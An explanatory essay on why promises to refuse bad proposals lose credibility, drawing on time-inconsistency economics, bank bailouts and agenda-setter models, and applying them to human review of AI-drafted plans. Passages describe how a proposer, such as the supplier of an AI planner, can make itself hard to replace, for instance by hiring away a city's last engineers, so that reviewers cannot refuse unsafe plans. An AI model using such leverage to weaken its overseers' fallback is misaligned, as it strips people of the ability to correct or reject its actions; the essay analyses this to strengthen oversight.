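# Promises to refuse bad plans: why they lose credibility, and what bank bailouts teach AI oversight

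## What a promise to refuse is, and what can undermine it

A person or institution with the power to approve proposals makes a promise to refuse when it says in advance that it will turn down proposals of a certain kind. Governments have promised to let failing banks fail, and families and states have promised never to pay a ransom. Economists study such promises because many of them fail in the same way. The promiser is sincere, but when the proposal arrives, refusing it would do more harm than accepting it, and this is often easy to foresee.

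In a hypothetical city, a power board approves the operating plan for the electricity grid, which sets which power stations run and how much current each line carries. The board announces that it will reject any unsafe plan. Engineers draw up the plans at first, but then the city buys an AI planner whose plans are cheaper and usually better, and it doesn't replace the engineers as they retire. In the fifth year, one of the AI's plans would run a transmission line over dry hills hotter than the board's safety limit. The board's advisers estimate a one in fifty chance of a fire that would do $500 million in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. In the first year, the board would have rejected this plan without much debate, because the engineers could have drawn up another that burned only $2 million more in fuel. Now rejecting it means having people run the grid by hand who have never done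 so, and the advisers expect that to cause blackouts costing $40 million, so the board approves the plan.

The board still thinks the plan is unsafe and cares about fires as much as before, but refusing the plan now has worse consequences.

### The reviewer, the proposer and the fallback

The board is the *reviewer*, the person or body that can approve or reject a proposal but does not draft it. The *proposer* drafts the proposal and gains if the reviewer approves it. In the city, the proposer is the AI planner, or the firm that supplies it, whose gains are easier to identify. The *fallback* is what happens if the reviewer rejects the proposal; political economists call it the reversion outcome. *Dependence* is how much worse the fallback has become because people have come to rely on the proposer. Here it is $38 million, the difference between the cost of refusing in the fifth year and in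 the first. A town that never had competent engineers would also have a bad fallback, but reliance on its planner would not have caused it.

The board's legal power to veto a plan has not changed since the first day, but in practice the veto is only as good as the fallback. A board that weighs costs in this way will accept any plan whose expected harm is smaller than the cost of refusing. Under the same announced standard, it would have accepted an expected $2 million of harm in the first year and will accept almost $40 million in the fifth.

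One design for using powerful AI systems safely deliberately puts people in the board's position. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, calls it an open agency. People state a goal, and several AI models draft different plans for reaching it. Other models, independent of the first, compare and criticise the drafts. People choose a plan, and separate systems carry it out in steps, within budgets and schedules, while monitors check the results and feed revisions back. In the follow-up essay *Role Architectures*, choice "is a human function, supported by AI-enabled evaluation and explanation". The people in this arrangement are choosing an *AI-drafted plan*, which is a course of action that an AI system has generated and that people must approve before anyone acts on it.

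Drexler does not discuss fallbacks by that name, but his design helps keep them tolerable. He expects the people running such a system to discard most drafts routinely, and rejecting one draft does little harm when five others are available. *Role Architectures* adds that the stakes of any single proposal should be limited, with plans carried out in steps and open to revision. The city has kept neither protection. It has one planner and one plan, and demand will peak that afternoon.

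Adding a second AI model to evaluate the plans would give the board only limited help. A good evaluator could correct the estimated chance of fire from one in fifty to one in forty, but the blackouts would still cost $40 million. Extra drafts would also be of limited help if one model wrote them all. Drexler points out that one capable model could in principle fill all of his roles, but a city that relied on a single model in this way would have no planner if it stopped trusting that model.

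### Why an honest promise may not be believed

Even if the board had foreseen in the first year what would happen in the fifth, it quite possibly would still have wanted to refuse an unsafe plan. A supplier certain of refusal would do the extra work needed to keep every line under the limit, so the board would get a safe plan and avoid the blackouts. But a promise to refuse can only have this effect beforehand, because by the time the board sees an unsafe plan, the supplier has already done the work or skipped it.

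This is *time inconsistency*: a policy that is best when announced is no longer best when the policymaker must carry it out, even though the policymaker's aims have not changed. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the idea its standard form in 1977. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for their Nobel prize, retells one of their examples. An empty stretch of land is so exposed to storms that, given the cost of protecting residents, nobody should live there. If people believe that the government will never pay for protection, they stay away, which is the best result. But if they settle there anyway, protecting them may well be the right choice. People can foresee this, so they settle.

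A promise is *credible* when others believe it because, when the time comes, the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or no power to break it. The promiser's sincerity matters little. *Time Consistency*, a Money and Banking primer for general readers, similarly calls a policy time consistent if a future policymaker "lacks the opportunity or the incentive to renege". The power board has both, because it can vote yes and has a $30 million incentive to do so.

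*Discretion* is the freedom to choose whatever looks best at the moment of decision. A reviewer should want it for a decision that nobody anticipates, but it can do harm when people anticipate the decision and act accordingly. Money and Banking gives the example of kidnapping. Paying a large ransom may bring these hostages home, but larger payments can lead to more abductions, so over the years it may be better if negotiators are not free to pay.

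A *commitment* is an arrangement that removes the option of breaking a promise or penalizes breaking it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." He gave the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he will go no higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it. Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, which would undo the commitment.

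The power board could try something similar by asking the state for a law under which its approval of an overheated line has no legal effect. The law might contain a *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance that requires a stated action once it is met. For example, the grid operator might have to discard any plan that exceeds the limit. The law would probably also contain an *escape clause*, a provision that lets the promiser set the rule aside in stated circumstances, such as a heatwave that threatens hospitals. The more circumstances the clause covers, the more discretion the board regains. The law also would not change the fallback, so if the supplier sent an unsafe plan anyway, the city would still have blackouts.

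### Bailouts and "too big to fail"

Governments have faced the board's choice with banks. A bank borrows from depositors and other financial firms, often on terms that let them demand repayment immediately or within days, and lends much of that money out for years. If too many demand it at the same time, the bank cannot pay, even when most of its loans are sound. Its lenders then lose money and may fail too, and businesses that were counting on credit can't get it. A *bailout* is a government's use of public money to stop this, through a loan, a guarantee or the purchase of shares, so that the firm keeps operating or its creditors get paid.

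A firm is *too big to fail* when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. In *Too Big to Fail* (2010), the transcript of a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing on the crisis of 2007–2009, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US central bank, attributed this status to a firm's "size, complexity, interconnectedness, and critical functions". The phrase is a little misleading, because by his description a firm of moderate size could qualify if enough others relied on a service that only it provided.

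The bank asking for rescue is the proposer and the government is the reviewer. The fallback, if the government refuses, is bankruptcy during a panic. Bernanke told the commission that governments have strong short-run incentives to prevent such a bankruptcy, but that in the longer run the existence of these firms creates severe *moral hazard*. Moral hazard is taking more risk, or less care, because someone else is expected to bear the loss. People who lend to a bank they expect the government to save have little reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money.

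Bernanke placed some of his hope in *resolution*, the winding up or restructuring of a failing firm under special law, outside ordinary bankruptcy. Resolution is meant to let a large firm fail without bringing down its neighbours, which would make the fallback to a bailout less damaging. Money and Banking argues that merely outlawing bailouts is not enough, because legislators can repeal the law in the next crisis, and that the only way to prevent a bailout is to make sure the alternative is not an economic disaster.

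### Other reasons for going back on a promise

People also break promises for reasons unrelated to time inconsistency. From outside, the result looks the same, because the reviewer promised to refuse a plan and then approved it.

The most respectable reason to break such a promise is new information. Suppose that before the summer plan arrives, a test shows that the line over the hills can safely run ten degrees hotter than its old rating. The board approves a plan it had promised to reject, and nobody should complain, because the first-year board would have done the same had it known about the test. Time inconsistency can undermine a promise without any such surprise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result does not come from governments reacting to unforeseen shocks, or from a conflict between what the government wants and what its citizens want.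 In the simplest version of the argument, the promise fails even though nothing is uncertain and everyone predicts the future correctly.

Dependence is sometimes itself a new fact. If the first-year board never imagined losing its engineers, its reversal is at least partly an ordinary response to changed circumstances, and the fault lies in a promise made without much thought. If the board foresaw the loss and made the promise for that situation, the reversal is time inconsistency. Actual cases are likely to be mixtures, and a reviewer that is backing down will be tempted to describe its reasons as new.

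Weakness of will is a different failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) defines it as acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment, such as staying on the couch in front of the television after judging that it is time to start grading papers. *Self-control and Akrasia* uses the case of Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song to his death. It describes him without the ropes, freely jumping overboard while judging that he ought to stay on the ship. The power board does not have this problem, because on the morning of the vote it judges that approving the plan is best. A board whose members always did what they judged best would approve the plan even faster.

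Money and Banking uses the same story of Ulysses and the Sirens to illustrate commitment in economic policy. The comparison is reasonable because the rope holds Ulysses whatever his reason for wanting to jump. One can also read the song as changing what he wants, and behavioural economists often use "time inconsistency" for preferences that shift in this way. In Kydland and Prescott's sense, the aims stay fixed, so a reviewer may be rational, well informed and consistent in its aims and still break its promise.

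Schelling's house-buyer would be bluffing if he skipped the bet and told the seller that he could not afford more than $16,000, because the statement is false when he makes it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from Schelling's later book on military threats, says that some nations bluff, while others "make threats sincerely and change their minds when the chips were down". The power board is sincere in the first year, and an investigator would find no lie in its minutes from that time. The supplier could still guess how the later vote will go just from knowing that the engineers have left.

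## Why refusing stops being the best choice when the day comes

The supplier guesses how the board will vote before deciding how carefully to work. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the same order of events to argue against planning the economy with optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer moving systems. At each moment, the controller looks at the current situation, works out where each available action would lead, and picks the best one. This works for a rocket because its path depends only on where it is and how the controller steers it. But savers, builders and firms change what they do today based on what they expect the government to do next.

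### The argument in two periods

Kydland and Prescott assume conditions that favor the government. Everyone agrees on how to measure social welfare, S, and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. In the first period, people make a decision, x₁, such as where to build a house. In the second period, the government chooses a policy, p₂, and people respond with another decision, x₂.

If the government could settle p₂ at the start and never revisit it, a change in p₂ would affect welfare in two ways. It would have effects in the second period, and it would also change x₁, because people would know in the first period which policy was coming. The calculation of the best p₂ therefore includes this term:

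∂x₁/∂p₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The term before the bracket is how much people's first decision changes when they expect a different policy. The bracket is how much welfare changes when that decision changes, including through its effect on what people do later.

A government that waits until the second period chooses its policy after people have made their first decision. No policy can change that decision now, so a government that calculates correctly leaves out the term for the policy's effect on welfare through it. The government picks the best policy for the current situation, which is usually not the one it would have fixed in advance. But people foresaw this when they made their first decision, so the result is worse than if the government had been bound to the earlier choice. The two calculations agree only if the omitted term is zero, either because people's first decision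 does not depend on the policy they expect or because changes in that decision do not affect welfare.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. A government with discretion would carry out this policy. The word can mislead, because the paper's main claim is that the consistent policy is generally worse than the best plan, which is inconsistent.

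### Houses on a flood plain

The storm-coast story in the previous section is based on the paper's best-known example, which is set on a flood plain where nobody should build and where protection requires costly dams and levees. Each person knows that if he and others build there, the government will protect them. So unless a law forbids building, people build houses and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees. Each builder is counting on the others, because a single house would probably not justify a levee.

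Here, the homeowners who ask for flood protection are the proposers, and the government is the reviewer. Before anyone built on the land, refusing protection would have left a field to flood. Building the houses created a dependence on protection, so refusing now would leave a town to flood.

Jakarta, a modern case, floods often and increasingly badly, and the government has proposed a sea wall. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) uses a model in which developers and residents take flood risk into account to measure "coastal moral hazard". In the model, government intervention leads to severe lock-in on the coast, and fewer people move inland even over the long run. Incentives to locate inland reduce the problem. Because these results come from a model, they indicate how strong the effect could be but do not document a government breaking its word.

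Kydland and Prescott also use patents as a brief example. Once somebody has invented a new product, the efficient policy is to let every firm make it, so a government that decided afresh each time would protect no inventions. Few people would seriously propose this. People instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly prices, so they are already choosing among rules.

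The paper applies the same reasoning to inflation. Once workers and firms have agreed wages expecting stable prices, a little extra inflation makes labour cheaper and lowers unemployment. A central bank that always does what looks best at the time will therefore inflate. Workers expect this and demand higher wages to match, so the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment.

### A reviewer with a bad fallback

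The same thing happens to a reviewer in this example with invented numbers. A good plan is worth +10 to the reviewer and a bad plan −20. The proposer gains 5 from an approved good plan, 8 from an approved bad one (perhaps because bad plans take less work), and nothing from a rejected plan. The reviewer can tell good plans from bad but has time to consider only one.

| | Fallback 0 | Fallback −30, promise not believed | Fallback −30, promise believed |
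|---|---|---|---|
| What the proposer expects for a bad plan | Rejection, since 0 beats −20 | Approval, since −20 beats −30 | Rejection |
| Proposer's gain from a bad plan | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Proposer's gain from a good plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan the proposer sends | Good | Bad | Good |
| Reviewer's result | +10 | −20 | +10 |

With a fallback of −30, the reviewer gains 30 points if the proposer believes its promise to refuse bad plans. The reviewer loses nothing in this example, because a proposer who expects rejection sends a good plan and the reviewer never has to use the fallback. But the proposer can also read the table, so it knows that rejecting a bad plan would leave the reviewer 10 points worse off than approving it.

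The reviewer will reject a bad plan only if the fallback is better, so refusal stops being credible when the fallback drops below the plan's value of −20. If the fallback started at 0, dependence can lower it by up to 20 points before the reviewer's promise fails. For the power board, the threshold was the unsafe plan's expected loss of $10 million, and the cost of refusal probably passed that well before the vote in the fifth year.

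The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a fallback of −19, the reviewer still gets good plans and a result of +10, but with a fallback of −21 it gets −20. A two-point drop in the fallback lowers the reviewer's result by 30 points, even though it refuses in neither case. A reviewer that judged its position by the quality of the plans it received would notice nothing wrong while its fallback sank from 0 to −19. To get any warning, it would have to estimate directly how bad refusing would be, even in years when it had no reason to refuse.

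A promise to reject bad plans can deter the proposer even if it doubts the reviewer will keep it. If the proposer thinks the reviewer will reject a bad plan with probability q, sending one is worth 8 × (1 − q) on average. That is less than 5 when q is above 3/8, so a 40 percent chance that the promise will be kept is enough. The reviewer therefore has some ability to bluff when the proposer is unsure what the fallback is. When the proposer knows the numbers and expects the reviewer to act on them, q is zero.

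### What the argument assumes

The example depends on the reviewer being able to reconsider. If a machine or a law automatically discarded every bad plan, the proposer would send a good one and the reviewer would get +10, even with a fallback of −30. The economist V. V. Chari points out in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988) that once a government has truly committed itself, its later wish to change policy no longer matters. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years, which would leave little room for doing whatever looks best at the moment.

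The example also requires a fallback below −20. If the fallback stays above that, the reviewer wants to reject bad plans anyway and doesn't need a promise. A town whose fallback was −30 from the beginning would have the same problem, but it could see this on the first day. A fallback that worsens later can ruin a promise that was credible when the reviewer made it. On the flood plain, the people who want the levee worsen the fallback themselves, and some proposers may do this deliberately.

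The most important assumption is that the proposer responds to what it expects the reviewer to do. Suppose it would send the same plan whatever the reviewer did, because it has made an honest mistake or cannot do any better. If the plan is bad, approving it gives −20 and rejecting it gives −30, so a binding promise to reject it would leave the reviewer 10 points worse off without improving the plan. Approving it is then the lesser evil and the correct choice. The same goes for a government deciding whether to protect a town whose founders settled there without considering levees. In Kydland and Prescott's formula, ∂x₁/∂p₂, the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, is zero.

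Whether the board's likely vote affects what others do beforehand needs checking case by case. The city's AI planner may well produce the same plans however the board is likely to vote. But the firm that supplies the planner can take the board's likely vote into account when it decides how much to spend on testing.

The proposer must also have something to gain from a bad plan. If the 5 and the 8 were swapped, the proposer would send good plans without any threat. Kydland and Prescott's model seems to contain no such conflict between the government and its citizens. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls this harmony "somewhat illusory", because citizens have the same kind of interests but each looks after his own. In her account, the problem requires that people's expectations of policy shape what they do now, and that what they do affects others. The builder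 on the flood plain enjoys the house, while everyone shares the cost of the levee. Chari similarly traces the problem to having more than one decision-maker.

### Whether the reviewer has done anything wrong

A reviewer that approves the bad plan can easily defend its choice. Approving led to −20, and refusing, the only alternative, would have been 10 points worse, at −30.

Kydland and Prescott accept this defence. They write that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently" and that short-sightedness is not the cause, because such a policymaker takes the whole future into account. The problem is that no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do now. Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules, and they say explicitly that this is not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

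So the person who votes on the day may be blameless even though the arrangement loses 30 points. *Time Consistent Institutional Design*, a later paper, describes discretionary choices as normatively indefensible, but it treats this as a reason to ask how a commitment should be designed, which is compatible with Kydland and Prescott's view. If anyone deserves criticism, it is more likely for what happened earlier, when the reviewer could still have bound itself or kept its fallback above −20. In the city, the decision not to replace the engineers deserves more scrutiny than the vote in the fifth year.

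The defence gets weaker if the reviewer expects more proposals. Refusing once loses the reviewer 10 points. If that convinced the proposer to send good plans from then on, the reviewer would gain 30 points in every later round. Chari shows that when the same situation recurs forever, a government's wish to keep people's trust can sometimes sustain the good policy without a binding device. But a reviewer cannot count on one refusal to change the proposer's expectations, and if the fallback is bad enough, the loss from refusing may be too large to risk.

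A better argument for discretion is that a proposer trying to send a good plan may send a bad one by accident, which the example assumes never happens. Suppose it happens with probability e. A reviewer that has committed to rejecting bad plans then gets, on average, 10 × (1 − e) − 30 × e. If e is 10 percent, this is +6, much better than the −20 it would get without the commitment, and the commitment is worth having as long as e is below 75 percent. If the fallback is −300 instead of −30, however, e has to be below about 9.7 percent.

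As refusal becomes more destructive, others have less reason to believe the promise, and the reviewer also has less reason to want to be bound by it, unless proposers rarely make mistakes. A reviewer with a fallback of −300 and a proposer that fails one time in ten would be right not to bind itself, even when deciding in advance with full knowledge of how the proposer will behave.

### Challenges to the result

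Encarnacion (1985), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Plans*, called Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules invalid. In a later paper, *The Source of Time Inconsistency in Optimal Plans*, he still rejected their proof and a related one by the economist Guillermo Calvo, but he agreed with the conclusion, so the dispute is mostly about how to prove it. He agreed because anyone who solves the problem again at a later date drops some condition that the original plan had to satisfy. Something close to this happens in the two-period case, where the government stops counting its effect on x₁ once x₁ is in the past.

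Wohltmann and Krömer (1989), in *On the notion of time-consistency*, pointed out that economists define time consistency in more than one way, and that in some models one rival definition differs from Kydland and Prescott's. Two economists could then disagree about whether a policy is time consistent even if they agree about what everyone would do.

Bennett McCallum raised a more serious objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a central bank will not necessarily give in to temptation just because it cannot bind itself, since it could simply decline to inflate. He also doubted that a contract between the government and the bank would help, because the government has the same motive to back down and the contract would only move the problem. Lars Svensson, in a published comment on Stokey's paper, replied that no one, including McCallum, had produced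 a model in which simply declining to inflate ("just do it") is an equilibrium, meaning a course the bank would have reason to stick to.

The reviewer in the example approves the bad plan because its payoffs give no value to keeping its word. If it counted breaking a promise as a loss of more than 10 points, it would refuse, and a proposer who knew this would send good plans. Some people and institutions do value their word this much, so the assumption that a reviewer will always take the lesser evil is sometimes false. But the proposer has to know that it is dealing with such a reviewer, and any reviewer can claim to be one. The more the reviewer depends on the proposer, the more it also has to value its word. With a fallback of −300, it would have to value its word at more than 280 points.

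Central banks had an easier solution, which was to stop trying to push unemployment below its natural rate. In another comment on the same paper, Peter Ireland gives a simple model in which excess inflation equals b × α, where b is the weight the bank puts on unemployment and α is how far below its natural rate the bank tries to push it. If the bank stops trying, α is zero and the temptation to inflate disappears. Svensson thinks something like this is the best single explanation for why the inflation bias seems to have gone away in many countries. The power board has no equivalent solution. The central bank lost nothing by giving up its unemployment target, because it could not reach that target through predictable inflation. The board is trying to avoid $40 million in blackouts, and it would make little sense to advise it to stop caring about them.

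The historical evidence from inflation is also open to dispute. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* objects that the time-inconsistency literature assumes an implausible view of monetary policy. In a discussion of Stokey's paper, Greg Mankiw suggested that central bankers overestimated how much the economy could produce in the 1970s and underestimated it in the 1990s. On his account, the later bankers were lucky, and their policy was no less discretionary. If he is right, the inflation of the 1970s, the most famous case of time inconsistency, resulted largely from bad estimates, and better ones would have helped more than a commitment.

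Stokey accepts the theoretical result but thinks it explains less of the world's bad policy than one might expect. Many of the biggest blunders, she writes, seem to come from incompetence or pressure from special interests. She also observes that countries with stable governments often build reputations for honouring their debts and keeping taxes on capital moderate, although economists understand little about how a government acquires such a reputation.

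Stokey's own case for rules relies on the risk of bad governments. In her model, households decide whether to invest before the government sets the tax on capital. A farsighted government wants people to keep investing, so it holds that tax low enough on average to make investment worthwhile. A myopic one taxes capital heavily whenever it needs money. If households think either kind may be in office, the farsighted government has to tax capital even less to reassure them, and it makes up the revenue with higher taxes on labour. A simple legal cap on the capital tax is slightly worse than leaving a farsighted government free to choose, but in Stokey's numerical example the cap becomes better once the chance of a myopic government exceeds 40 percent.

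A similar argument applies to a promise to refuse. The power board's first-year members might have kept their word despite serious consequences, but some will be gone by the fifth year. A supplier planning that far ahead has to guess who will replace them, so a rule that binds careless successors could improve the plans it sends even while the original members are still in office.

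## How proposers behave once they expect approval

In the numerical example, the proposer could send only a good plan or a bad one. Most proposers choose from a range, and one that knows the fallback can work out how far it can tilt a plan in its own favour and still have it approved. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this for public budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible puts one figure to a vote. Voters can accept or reject it but not amend it, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that neither side chooses.

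### The most a reviewer will accept

Suppose the reviewer wants to spend 10 and judges any outcome by its distance from 10, whether above or below. If it refuses a proposal, the amount spent is a fallback q, which is below 10 and therefore 10 − q away from what it wants. It will accept a proposal that exceeds 10 by no more than that distance, so the largest proposal it accepts is 20 − q. That is 12 when q is 8, and 20 when q is 0.

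A proposer that knows q will ask for exactly q, which leaves the reviewer no better off than if it had refused. In this model, a fallback of zero leads to the largest budget, even though it may look like a protection against waste.

Suppose the reviewer promises to reject any proposal above 11. If q is 9 or more, it would do so anyway, so the promise adds nothing. If q is 0, a proposal of 19 is 9 away from the reviewer's ideal and the fallback is 10 away, so the reviewer accepts 19 despite the promise. As q falls, the reviewer's result gets worse gradually, whereas in the two-plan example it collapsed at a threshold. Each one-point drop in q raises the highest proposal the reviewer will accept by one point.

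Oregon's school districts provide some evidence. Until 1987, a district whose voters rejected its operating levy often had to fall back on spending little or nothing. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending, without adjusting for inflation, so a rejection did much less damage. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the districts' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

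The result depends on the proposer having only one chance. A reviewer that expected a milder proposal the next day would refuse 20 and wait. A follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), studies officials who can hold several elections in a row and officials who do not know who will turn out.

### Making oneself hard to replace

Romer and Rosenthal's official takes the fallback as given, but many proposers can change it. Suppose that before making its proposal, the proposer can lower the fallback, perhaps by selling below cost until its rivals close, and loses half a point for each point it lowers it. If the reviewer is certain to reject anything above 11, the proposer gains nothing by pushing the fallback below 9. If the reviewer will accept whatever beats the fallback, the proposer can give up 4.5 points to push it from 9 to 0, which raises the largest acceptable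 proposal from 11 to 20.

So expected approval can itself cause dependence. In the city's case, dependence came first and weakened the board's promise. Here the proposer already doubts the promise, which makes it worthwhile to create the dependence. This works only if the reviewer cannot rebuild its fallback before the vote. A city that could hire a new team of engineers within a month would not have this problem.

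A bank can make its rescue more likely by growing. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) summarises a model by the economist Xavier Freixas in which the cost of closing a bank rises with its assets. When a bank fails, the regulator compares the costs of closure and rescue, and above a certain size rescue is cheaper. The model assumes that closure costs rise faster than rescue costs as banks grow. This is plausible for a bank that handles a large share of a country's payments, but less clearly true of one that is merely big. The paper also cites a study of bank mergers by Penas and Unal, which found that reaching too-big-to-fail size was a main source of the gains to bondholders.

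A proposer can also become hard to replace without growing. The firm that supplies the city's planner might offer the city's last grid engineers better-paid jobs. The engineers would be pleased and the city would save their salaries, but the board would then have nobody to call if it rejected a plan.

### Failing together

A small bank can worsen the government's fallback by taking the same risks as other banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model has two banks of equal size, a regulator, and outside investors who could run a bank's assets, though less well than a bank could. Each bank first takes insured deposits and lends to one of two industries. Their loans succeed or fail together if they choose the same industry, and independently if they choose different ones. If a bank fails, the regulator can rescue it, sell it to the other bank if that one has survived, or sell it to the outside investors.

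This example uses invented figures that fit the model. A bank that stays open expects to make $60 million on its next round of lending. Outsiders would make $20 million from the same assets, so that is the most they will pay. A surviving bank can therefore buy its failed rival for $20 million and gain $40 million. If only one bank fails, the regulator sells it to the survivor, and the failed bank's owners get nothing.

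If both banks fail, only the outsiders are left to buy them, and selling to them wastes $40 million per bank. Rescuing a bank means giving up its $20 million sale price. If each dollar the government has to raise in a hurry costs the economy an extra 50 cents, each rescue costs the economy $10 million, so the regulator rescues both. The table shows how this affects the first bank when each bank's loans have a 90 percent chance of success.

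| What happens to the first loans | Chance, different industries | Chance, same industry | First bank's expected later profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks' loans succeed | 81% | 90% | $60 million |
| Only the first bank's succeed | 9% | 0% | $100 million |
| Only its rival's succeed | 9% | 0% | $0 |
| Both banks' loans fail | 1% | 10% | $60 million |
| Average later profit | $58.2 million | $60 million | |

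Each bank does $1.8 million better by copying the other. Its own chance of failing is 10 percent either way, but copying raises the chance that both fail from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the regulator could commit to selling both banks to outsiders when they fail together, a joint failure would be worth nothing to their owners. Lending to different industries would then pay $57.6 million, compared with $54 million for copying, and the regulator would have to carry out its threat 1 percent of the time. With these figures, that commitment beats a policy of rescue as long as loans succeed more than 75 percent of the time.

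Besides the outsiders' lack of skill, the model depends on Acharya and Yorulmazer's assumption that owners left with too small a stake will choose bad projects that benefit them privately. Without that assumption, a government could rescue both banks and still discourage copying by taking more than a third of the shares in return, because a rescue would then be worth less to the owners than the chance to buy a failed rival. But if the owners need to keep more than two-thirds of the shares to run the bank properly, the government can't take that much.

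Some evidence supports the model's account of both regulators and banks, but the evidence on regulators is better. Brown and Dinc studied bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Jain and Gupta, who found that US regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. That fits the model, but bank managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations, since the market is more forgiving of a loss that everyone has made. Acharya and Yorulmazer consider it an open empirical question how much each motive matters relative to the other. They also note that competition discourages copying, because banks that lend to the same borrowers cut into each other's margins.

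Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result in a model with many banks and a central bank. Each bank first decides how much to invest in long-term projects using short-term debt and how much cash to keep in reserve. If a crisis comes and the projects need more money, the central bank decides whether to lower interest rates so that banks without reserves can borrow enough to carry on. Low rates affect the whole economy. They take money from savers and fund projects that are not worth doing, and much of this damage does not depend on how many banks are in trouble.

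Suppose there are ten banks, low rates do a fixed 50 points of damage, and saving a bank is worth 8 points after counting what savers lose. The central bank will then cut rates if at least seven banks have no reserves. A bank that expects the others to keep reserves has to keep them too, because the central bank won't cut rates to save it alone. But as Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." If a bank expects the others to keep no reserves, it can count on low rates, and holding cash would only mean giving up the profit its rivals earn by investing theirs.

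Banks' expectations about the central bank are self-fulfilling. If they expect it to be tough, they keep reserves, and it has no reason to intervene. If they expect it to be soft, they keep none, and it intervenes, although its aims are the same in both cases. A more severe crisis can even make banks less careful, because a shock that will hit all ten banks is more likely to bring help than one that will hit four of them. Given a choice, the banks also arrange to get into trouble at the same time. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, because investors usually value a firm more if it does well when others do badly.

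The crucial assumption is that help is untargeted and has a large fixed cost. Farhi and Tirole consider a government that can also give money to particular banks. It cannot tell perfectly which banks are in distress, so some of the money goes to healthy ones. Low interest rates therefore remain part of the best response, and banks still have reason to gamble together.

### Precautions that other people drop

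People who neither propose nor review also respond to expected approval. Acharya and Yorulmazer describe an older model by Penati and Protopapadakis in which banks choose which markets to enter and uninsured depositors decide what interest to demand. If many banks fail together, the regulator pays these depositors even though they are uninsured. Depositors therefore accept lower interest from banks that are likely to fail alongside many others, and banks crowd into the same markets to borrow at those lower rates. Penati and Protopapadakis assume the regulator's generosity, whereas Acharya and Yorulmazer derive it from the regulator's goals.

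The loss of possible buyers probably does more damage. Investors who expect banks to fail have a reason to keep cash ready, because failing banks sell cheaply. Farhi and Tirole point out that specialist buyers lose this reason if everyone expects the government to rescue the banks. When the crisis comes, nobody has the money to take over a failed bank, so the fallback is worse than if people had expected a refusal.

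The city's hospitals, which keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, might do something similar. After years in which the board has approved every plan, a hospital manager could reasonably decide to spend the generator maintenance money on nurses. One hospital's decision barely changes the cost of a blackout, but if they all decide the same way, refusing a plan might cost the city $60 million instead of $40 million, and the board would approve even riskier plans. The problem arises because no hospital bears the cost of its own choice's effect on the board's later vote. Timing matters too, because the board cannot make the hospitals buy generators on the afternoon of the vote.

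These people can act this way without wanting a bad plan approved. The manager correctly expects the power to stay on, and the depositor correctly expects the regulator to pay. Farhi and Tirole quote Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, who said in the summer of 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance." He may have been right about his own position, since a bank that stopped would have earned less than its rivals during the boom and might have been no safer in the crisis that followed. Honest mistakes also make things worse. If some banks run down their reserves because they misjudge the risk, help becomes more likely, which gives better-informed banks a reason to do the same.

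### Money already spent

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state-owned firms in socialist economies around 1980, gave this condition its usual name, the *soft budget constraint*. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects somebody to cover its losses. Its managers then have little reason to control costs or turn down doubtful investments. Farhi and Tirole use Kornai's term for the problem in their model.

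Governments may cover such losses to protect jobs or for political reasons, but Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a lender interested only in its own money can end up doing the same. In their model, a borrower knows whether its project is good or poor, but the lender does not. After the first loan, a good project finishes and repays it, while a poor one needs a second loan, and the lender has to decide whether to make it.

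Suppose a poor project needs two loans of $10 million each and pays back $14 million. A lender that knew at the start that the project was poor would refuse, since it would be spending $20 million to get $14 million. But once it has made the first loan, stopping would lose the whole $10 million, while making the second would reduce the total loss to $6 million, so it continues. A borrower with a poor project may enjoy running it to the end but stay away if it expects the lender to stop. Such a borrower can see in advance that the lender will continue, so it applies.

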